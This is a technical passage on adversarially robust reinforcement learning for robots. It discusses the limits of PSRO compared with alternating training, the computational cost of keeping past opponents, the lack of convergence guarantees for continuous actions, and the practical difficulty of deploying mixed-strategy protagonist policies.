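These robot experiments compare objectives, and all the game-based objectives used PSRO, so the results don't show whether PSRO beats alternating training on the robots. They also don't show whether the protagonist needed a mixture of policies, because the experiments don't compare the mixture with its best single policy.

The closest comparison comes from a small grid world in which the disturbance hides a goal and the protagonist searches for it. The equilibrium requires the disturbance to choose the hiding place at random. When both players trained continuously against each other, their policies became almost deterministic and kept cycling, and the protagonist's worst-case cost never fell below 9. The game's need for randomisation is a plausible cause of the cycling, beyond training noise.

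### The price of keeping past opponents

Even alternating training takes a lot of computation. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) points out that training a learned disturbance alongside the protagonist roughly doubles the number of simulated steps. PSRO needs even more computation. In the FARR experiments, each round trained one protagonist and three further policies to check whether the new settings were feasible, at 6 or 7 million steps each. The payoff table also grows with the number of protagonists and settings. Ten protagonists and thirty settings make 300 pairs, which need 30,000 runs at 100 runs per pair. A single robot experiment took about 72 hours on a computer with 128 logical processor cores.

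The responses are still approximate, so when a search finds no improvement, one may exist that the learning algorithm missed. Lanier and colleagues acknowledge that PSRO has no convergence guarantee for continuous actions, but they report that its mixtures were hard for opponents to exploit in practice. Random search for disturbances was adequate with two parameters, but they identify it as a limitation for problems with many parameters.

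A mixed equilibrium strategy for the protagonist is also awkward to deploy, because the machine has to store every policy in the mixture and secretly draw one before each run. As Plaksin and Kalev object, the guarantee covers only the average, so it doesn't help an engineer who has to certify every run.

A single controller can replace the mixture when the cost is convex in the protagonist's choice or, by Kuhn's theorem, when a stochastic network has enough memory to reproduce the mixture. The protagonists in the robot experiments had recurrent memory, so one network might have been able to replace several, but training would still have had to find it.
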